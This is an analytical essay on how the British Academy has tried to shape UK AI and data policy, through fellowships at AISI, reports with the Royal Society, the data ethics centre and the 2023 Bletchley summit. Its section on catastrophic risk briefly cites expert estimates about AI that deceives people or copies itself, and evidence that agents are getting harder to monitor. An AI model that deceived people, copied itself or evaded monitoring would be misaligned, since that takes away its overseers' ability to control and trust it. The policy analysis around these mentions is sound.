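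The survey was not a product of the fellowship, however. The researchers finished collecting answers before the Academy announced the award, and they credit other funders. *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, a 2026 conference paper by O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues, is closest in subject to the fellowship. It examines what public values AI safety researchers express and how they describe society's needs. Canhui Liu, one of its co-authors, said in an interview for the GenAI Hub's *Meet the Researcher* that work with Stilgoe on AI safety research could improve policymaking by showing that safety is social and political as well as technical. Neither the paper's abstract nor the interview mentions the fellowship or the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also lists Stilgoe as a co-investigator, under a separate grant, on a project about the privacy risks of AI that works out where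 a photograph was taken.

Stilgoe does not seem to have published anything yet that credits the £93,866 fellowship. This may be because academic papers take a long time to publish, or because the scheme encourages fellows to write internal briefings that the public never sees. Stilgoe may have changed how AISI thinks about risk, as the Academy wanted, but nobody outside the institute can check. A short public account of each fellowship, giving the host's question and what the host did with the answer, would make such influence much easier to check, even if the host had to leave out some details.

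The Innovation Fellows who started in March 2026 work on sustainability, according to the British Academy (2026), so there was no new digital society group that year. The Academy's *Innovation Fellowships 2026-27* (2026) invited applications by August for fellowships that start in March 2027 and are worth up to £120,000 each. Only two of the six topics come under digital society. The *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2026-27, Route B Policy-led Scope Summary* (British Academy, 2026) describes both. One fellow will work with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum on consumer protection and regulation in an economy that uses AI. The other will work with the Department for Work and Pensions and Skills England, studying which places and social groups most need help from the government's plan to train ten million workers in AI.

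The DRCF and Skills England have both asked for another fellow, which is probably the best public sign that hosts find the scheme useful. It is not a very strong one, because most hosts get a specialist's time largely at someone else's expense. AISI is not among the new hosts, and the Academy was not recruiting a successor to the fellow there when Shah cited that placement in September 2026 as an example of the Academy's work.

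### The Digital Society programme

The British Academy's *Digital Society* describes the wider policy programme that the fellowships belong to. The programme began in 2022, when the Government Office for Science commissioned the Academy to examine how government could support new technology without entrenching inequality. The working group for this year-long project included Carrie Heitmeyer from that office and academics such as Helen Margetts, and the Academy published a report and a policy brief. Because the office had requested the advice and helped produce it, the work at least had a definite reader.

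Late in 2023 the Academy turned to a much broader question of its own, "What makes a good digital society?", which it planned to answer in four stages:

1. Possibilities: what different people hope for and fear from a digital society.
2. Principles: the values that should underpin a good one.
3. Processes: the mechanisms that could put those principles into effect.
4. Practices: what a good digital society looks like in everyday use.

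*What are the Possibilities of a Good Digital Society?* (Mankoo and Digby, 2024) explains that principles are useful when policy changes fast but are easy to misunderstand or misapply, so the plan then covers processes and practices.

The first stage produced thirteen discussion papers in 2024, some sharply critical of the government. Peter Bloom rejects Britain's "pro-innovation" approach as too market-driven and proposes collective ownership and local production instead. Helen Jay thinks ministers concentrate too much on growth and on preventing harm. Her model is public service broadcasting, in which the BBC and Channel 4 must provide things society wants, such as trusted information, and treat their audience as citizens before consumers. Anna Dent contrasts two approaches to digital welfare. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, uses automated processes partly to influence how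 claimants behave, whereas some local schemes in Scotland and Liverpool build relationships with claimants and have improved claimants' chances of finding work. Dent admits such schemes may be hard to run nationally, but suggests practical first steps, such as designing services with claimants.

These writers could raise questions that a department would be unlikely to set for a fellow, but no department had requested their answers. An official could act on Dent's suggestions fairly soon, while Bloom's would require a change of government and probably of economic system.

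For the second stage, the British Academy's *Call for evidence* asked for examples of principles for digital technology and AI, to be submitted by 31 March 2025. The Academy planned to map the principles already in use and set out the "unique value" of the SHAPE disciplines in thinking about them. It is odd that the Academy called this value unique before it had received the evidence. The timing was also awkward, because the government had published its own five principles for AI two years earlier.

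The Academy does not appear to have published the map. In July 2026 its programme page still listed the call for evidence among the latest activities, and listed nothing from the stages on processes and practices. Almost three years after it began, the programme seems to have completed one of its four stages, and guidance on what regulators should do would come from the later ones.

### Formal submissions

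In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred plan was to let AI developers train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The British Academy's *Response to the UK Government consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is very short and takes no position on this plan. The Academy complained that the consultation had missed the most important issues, which it said were removing obstacles to research and education, making licensing clearer and more transparent, and raising creators' incomes. It offered to bring researchers together for a wider conversation.

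These aims can conflict. Scholars who want to analyse thousands of books by computer benefit from broad permission to copy them, while authors may earn more if anyone who copies their work has to pay. The Academy's Fellows include people with both interests, which may be why the response doesn't choose between them. But the government had to choose, and an organisation with so many lawyers and economists could have said which copying should require payment. Osborne's fellowship at DCMS, which covers AI and intellectual property, gave the Academy another chance to contribute, though the public may never see that contribution.

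In its submission for the autumn 2026 budget, the British Academy asked the government to protect the £22.6 billion it had promised for research and development, and to make university funding sustainable. It also wanted Britain to join the European Union's next research programme as soon as possible, keep visas attractive to foreign researchers and strengthen research in the regions. None of these five main requests is about AI, but the Academy used AI as a reason to fund its disciplines. It argued that the country needs to understand trust, governance and behaviour to benefit from the technology. It also credited philosophers at Oxford with helping to shape international approaches to AI governance and safety, but named no rule or decision they had changed.

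In his article for UKRI, Shah welcomed the funder's new strategy and asked it to word its calls for research on government priorities so that every discipline can contribute. He also asked other funders of AI to reserve a share of their money for the human questions, which would do more for this kind of research than the change in wording. The Human Genome Project is a precedent, as its American funders set aside roughly 3% to 5% of their budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications.

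No funder appears to have announced such a share since Shah's article came out in September 2026. Only three months have passed, and funders can easily agree with Shah and do nothing, because he named no funder, suggested no percentage and didn't say which research would count. BRAID is the nearest equivalent, but the AHRC was already funding it. The AHRC's job is to fund the arts and humanities, whereas Shah was asking for money from organisations that now spend it on the technology.

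## Working with the Royal Society and technical bodies

The British Academy's case for the humanities and social sciences is harder for ministers to dismiss as lobbying when it also comes from scientists and engineers, who have less to gain from it. The Academy had such an ally in the Royal Society, the national academy for the sciences, before it began using the SHAPE name. The two academies published a joint report on data governance in June 2017.

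### Joint reports on data and jobs

Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist who later ran UKRI, co-chaired the 2017 project for the Royal Society, and Genevra Richardson, a law professor, co-chaired it for the British Academy. Their working group also included Antony Walker of techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

*Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) found that existing regulators already did much of the necessary work, but too often in isolation. New uses of data had also made it hard to say which data were sensitive, since a list of someone's purchases, for example, can reveal an illness. The report recommended a set of principles for all data governance and a new body to oversee the whole system.

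The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) sets out one main principle, that data governance should promote human flourishing by helping individuals and communities to thrive. It lists four narrower principles under this one: protect individual and collective rights, make trade-offs openly and accountably, learn from success and failure, and strengthen democratic governance. Flourishing is too broad to settle many disputes, because researchers who want patients' records and patients who want to keep them private can both appeal to it. The principle about trade-offs is more useful, because an outsider can check whether a hospital explained who would gain from sharing records and who would bear the risk.

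The new body would look out for problems, set standards and propose solutions, while regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office kept their powers. In January 2018, when the government was planning a similar body, Richardson said that ethical principles for data would require the humanities and social sciences "alongside" STEM, and named law, ethics and psychology. This was two years before Shah's column in *Nature*.

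Later in 2018 the academies reviewed more than 160 papers on AI and work. According to the British Academy's *'The future of work is in our hands'* (2018), a consensus was emerging that 10–30% of UK jobs were automatable, and AI could widen inequality in the short term. Richardson (2018), in *Gauging the impact of artificial intelligence on work*, thought the evidence pointed to neither the end of work nor business as usual. The subject suited a partnership because engineers can estimate which tasks a machine could do, while economists and historians can study how employers use such machines. The estimates predate ChatGPT and today's AI agents, so they are a poor guide to the present.

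### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Ministers quickly took up the idea of a new body. Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, backed it on BBC radio the day the report came out, according to Research Professional News. In its November 2017 budget, the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on data and AI.

Lisa Davis, then the Academy's head of policy, described the centre in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world* (2018) as "in part a direct response" to the academies' recommendation. She had an interest in saying so, but other sources support her. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) also gives the recommendation partial credit, though the foundation had backed it too. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) cites the academies' report in a footnote,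 beside similar calls from a parliamentary committee and the Royal Statistical Society. It also mentions a Conservative manifesto commitment made weeks before the academies' report was published. "In part" therefore seems fair, and the footnote is better evidence of influence than anything that came out of the Academy's 2022 roundtable.

The academies wanted the centre to be durable, independent of government and closely connected to its decisions. In their joint response to the consultation, the British Academy and Royal Society supported the government's plan to give the centre a legal basis, but no regulatory powers. Davis worried most that the centre would become a talking shop, producing one-off reports on abstract issues.

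The government had promised to legislate as soon as possible but never did, so ministers could reorganise the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation whenever they liked. They closed its advisory board on 9 September 2023, according to a note on the UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), and The Record reported that they made no public announcement. In February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which employed about 33 people that spring, and in January 2025 they divided its work among other teams in DSIT. The minister Ian Murray later confirmed that the unit no longer existed "as a distinct directorate", in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

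The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) defends the centre's break-up by arguing that specialists would work closer to the teams adopting AI. They may well catch problems earlier there. But the original plan was for the centre to publish its advice and for the government to reply every year, and no such arrangement exists for specialists spread across a department. The academies' alliance probably helped to create the centre, but it could not stop later ministers from breaking it up.

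### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The agenda focused mainly on two dangers from frontier AI: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, said that existing international and domestic processes were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and automation. The government planned for only about 100 participants, so it arranged four official events beforehand to hear from more people.

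| Date | Host | Topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 October | Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI | Britain's strengths in AI safety and openings for international work |
| 12 October | British Academy | AI for the public good |
| 17 October | techUK | Opportunities, risks and the industry's solutions |
| 25 October | Royal Society | AI safety risks across the scientific disciplines |

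The Academy's event was a private roundtable of DSIT officials and SHAPE scholars. According to the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), participants wanted policymakers to consider near- and medium-term risks as well as long-term ones. Large language models could worsen misinformation, fraud and cybercrime, and biased models had already reinforced inequalities. Participants warned that "primarily spotlighting speculative, long-term risks" might undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. They also thought Britain was unlikely to lead the world in AI innovation but could lead it in responsibility and safety.

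This advice came too late to change the agenda, because the government had announced the focus on frontier AI on 4 September. Officials recorded some of it in their summary of the preparatory events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The summary includes suggestions that social scientists could help to tackle bias and that policy should reflect how AI interacts with society. According to the summary, participants broadly agreed with the summit's choice of frontier risks.

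According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), summit participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same "energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. The Academy's guests had asked for much the same, though so had many others. The government also said its new AI Safety Institute would study social harms such as bias. But when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said its work would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

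After the summit, the four national academies issued a joint statement, published by the Royal Academy of Engineering. They called for systems to mitigate both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They wrote that AI is "not solely a technical matter" and that scientists, engineers, medical researchers, social scientists and humanities scholars must work on it together. The academies did not repeat the word "speculative", but they still put more emphasis on present harms, calling the longer-term risks "important" while saying that the near-term ones "must be addressed".

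In the statement, scientists and engineers said publicly that technical expertise is not enough, which the Academy could not have achieved alone. However, four organisations can only sign what none of them objects to. The real disagreement is over how the government should divide its money and staff between present and future risks, and they did not address it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

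People who put catastrophic risks first have a strong reply to the roundtable. The worse an outcome would be, the lower the probability at which governments should start preparing for it. The philosopher Huw Price, a Fellow of the British Academy, argues along these lines in *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If Price is right, a critic who wants to dismiss a risk has to show that it is so improbable that its size doesn't matter, and calling it speculative is not enough.

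The risks also look much less distant than they did in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next five years, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no further precautions, the highest figure reported for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. AISI's evidence that agents are becoming harder to monitor adds to the worry. A minister who believed the chance was even a quarter of 21.5% could not sensibly wait for bias and misinformation to be solved before acting on these risks.

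These numbers are beliefs, and they are not estimates of the risk of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. But the study is a serious problem for anyone who still treats dangerous AI capabilities as a long-term concern.

It also helps the Academy in a way the roundtable did not anticipate. Even with practical precautions in place, the experts gave five risks, including inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, a better than 10% chance of catastrophe. They also ranked competition between developers, who may release unsafe systems to win a race, among the most severe risks. Economists and political scientists study all of these. The Academy would have a stronger case if it offered its scholars' help with catastrophic risks instead of contrasting those risks with present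 harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did. The experiments do not quite test the roundtable's claim, because people can stay worried about immediate harms and still lose confidence that the government is dealing with them.

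Governments might be easier to distract than the public, since ministers have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The history of the data ethics centre may be an example of such distraction. Leyser (2017) expected the centre to handle near-term questions and a separate body, which became the Ada Lovelace Institute, to handle long-term ones. In 2023 the government closed the centre's advisory board five days after announcing the summit's focus, and then launched an institute for frontier AI.

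The timing proves little, though. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and asks at each step whether talk of existential risk caused the effect. Nobody seems to have shown that such talk caused the centre's decline. The centre's new name replaces "ethics" with "adoption", which suggests that ministers' hopes for economic growth contributed at least as much.

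### Partners and critics

Some of the Academy's allies were blunter in 2023. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Before the summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, the directors of BRAID, responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They agreed that the government needed technical experts, but thought relying on them alone would repeat old mistakes. Car designers had tested seatbelts on dummies modelled on the average man, and women died at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned Covid patients.

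These examples show the danger of narrow expertise, but the missing expert was arguably a physiologist or a better statistician, not a philosopher. Vallor and Luger made a stronger case when they questioned the summit's aims. The government wanted to keep advanced AI aligned with "our values and intentions" and to prevent "significant" harm. They asked whose values those were and who would judge what was significant. Engineers have no special authority on either question. But Vallor and Luger went too far in calling safety "a human and social concern, not a technical one". The four academies' phrase "not solely a technical matter" is more accurate, since monitoring an AI agent is plainly a technical problem too.

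The Academy was more polite than Vallor and Luger because it was hosting an official event and had to agree its words with three other academies, while they could write what they thought. Its dependence on DSIT doesn't explain the difference, since BRAID also runs on public money. Vallor and Luger criticised the taskforce's choice of whom to hire, which gave officials a specific decision to change. The Academy got to meet those officials, but neither approach changed the summit's scope.

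Criticising AISI from outside and doing research inside it can support each other. Stilgoe's fellowship at the institute meant that the same network was doing both.

### Work with technologists since the summit

The Academy has stayed in contact with industry. In 2024 Hetan Shah joined a techUK panel before the Seoul AI summit with Antony Walker, who had served on the 2017 working group. The Academy also took part in the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the official summits but separate from the negotiations between governments. It co-hosted a debate there on AI and work in October 2023. On 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, it organised a panel on how the SHAPE disciplines could help to align AI with the public interest. The social psychologist Sonia Livingstone chaired it. The speakers included the head of an AI company and Shalom Lappin, a Fellow of the Academy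 and professor of natural language processing whose career shows how SHAPE and STEM can overlap.

*Doing AI Differently*, a project led by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Edinburgh and the AHRC, takes the Academy's argument further, from governing AI to designing it. The New Real's *Doing AI Differently* starts by observing that AI used to produce mostly numbers and now produces texts and images, which humanities scholars are trained to interpret. The project's leaders think these scholars should help design AI systems as well as criticise them afterwards. They also want alternatives to the few basic designs that nearly all current models rely on.

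According to UKRI's *Shaping AI design through the humanities*, the AHRC and its Canadian counterpart invited researchers to workshops where they would form teams and compete for funding. Each project has to build a working prototype that measurably improves how AI handles interpretation, for instance by keeping details of a patient's story that a standard form would lose. Engineers can then test whether the humanities help, but the humanities scholars will first have to agree on what counts as a better interpretation.

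### Social science at AISI

The AI Security Institute has partly accepted the Academy's point. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, with a deadline in June 2026, describes the institute's Societal Impacts team as "highly interdisciplinary". The team studies how frontier AI could help criminals, weaken trust in information and harm people's mental health. It uses methods from computational social science, behavioural science, machine learning and data science, and runs experiments in which people interact with AI systems. Desirable specialisms include political science, economics and criminology.

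This meets an important part of the Academy's case, because the institute is studying AI's effects on people as well as what models can do. But every field on the list lends itself to measurement, and law, philosophy and history are missing. The advertisement suggests that AISI mainly wants social scientists who can run experiments and analyse data, although it also allows for "another relevant field", and one advertisement for an engineer is weak evidence about a whole institute.

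Such researchers can find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, but experiments cannot settle how much dependence the government should tolerate or who should be liable for the harm. In 2018 the government promised the data ethics centre a board to advise on questions like these, with experts in ethics and law and "moral or religious thinkers". That board has closed, while the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, announced in July 2026, moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister.
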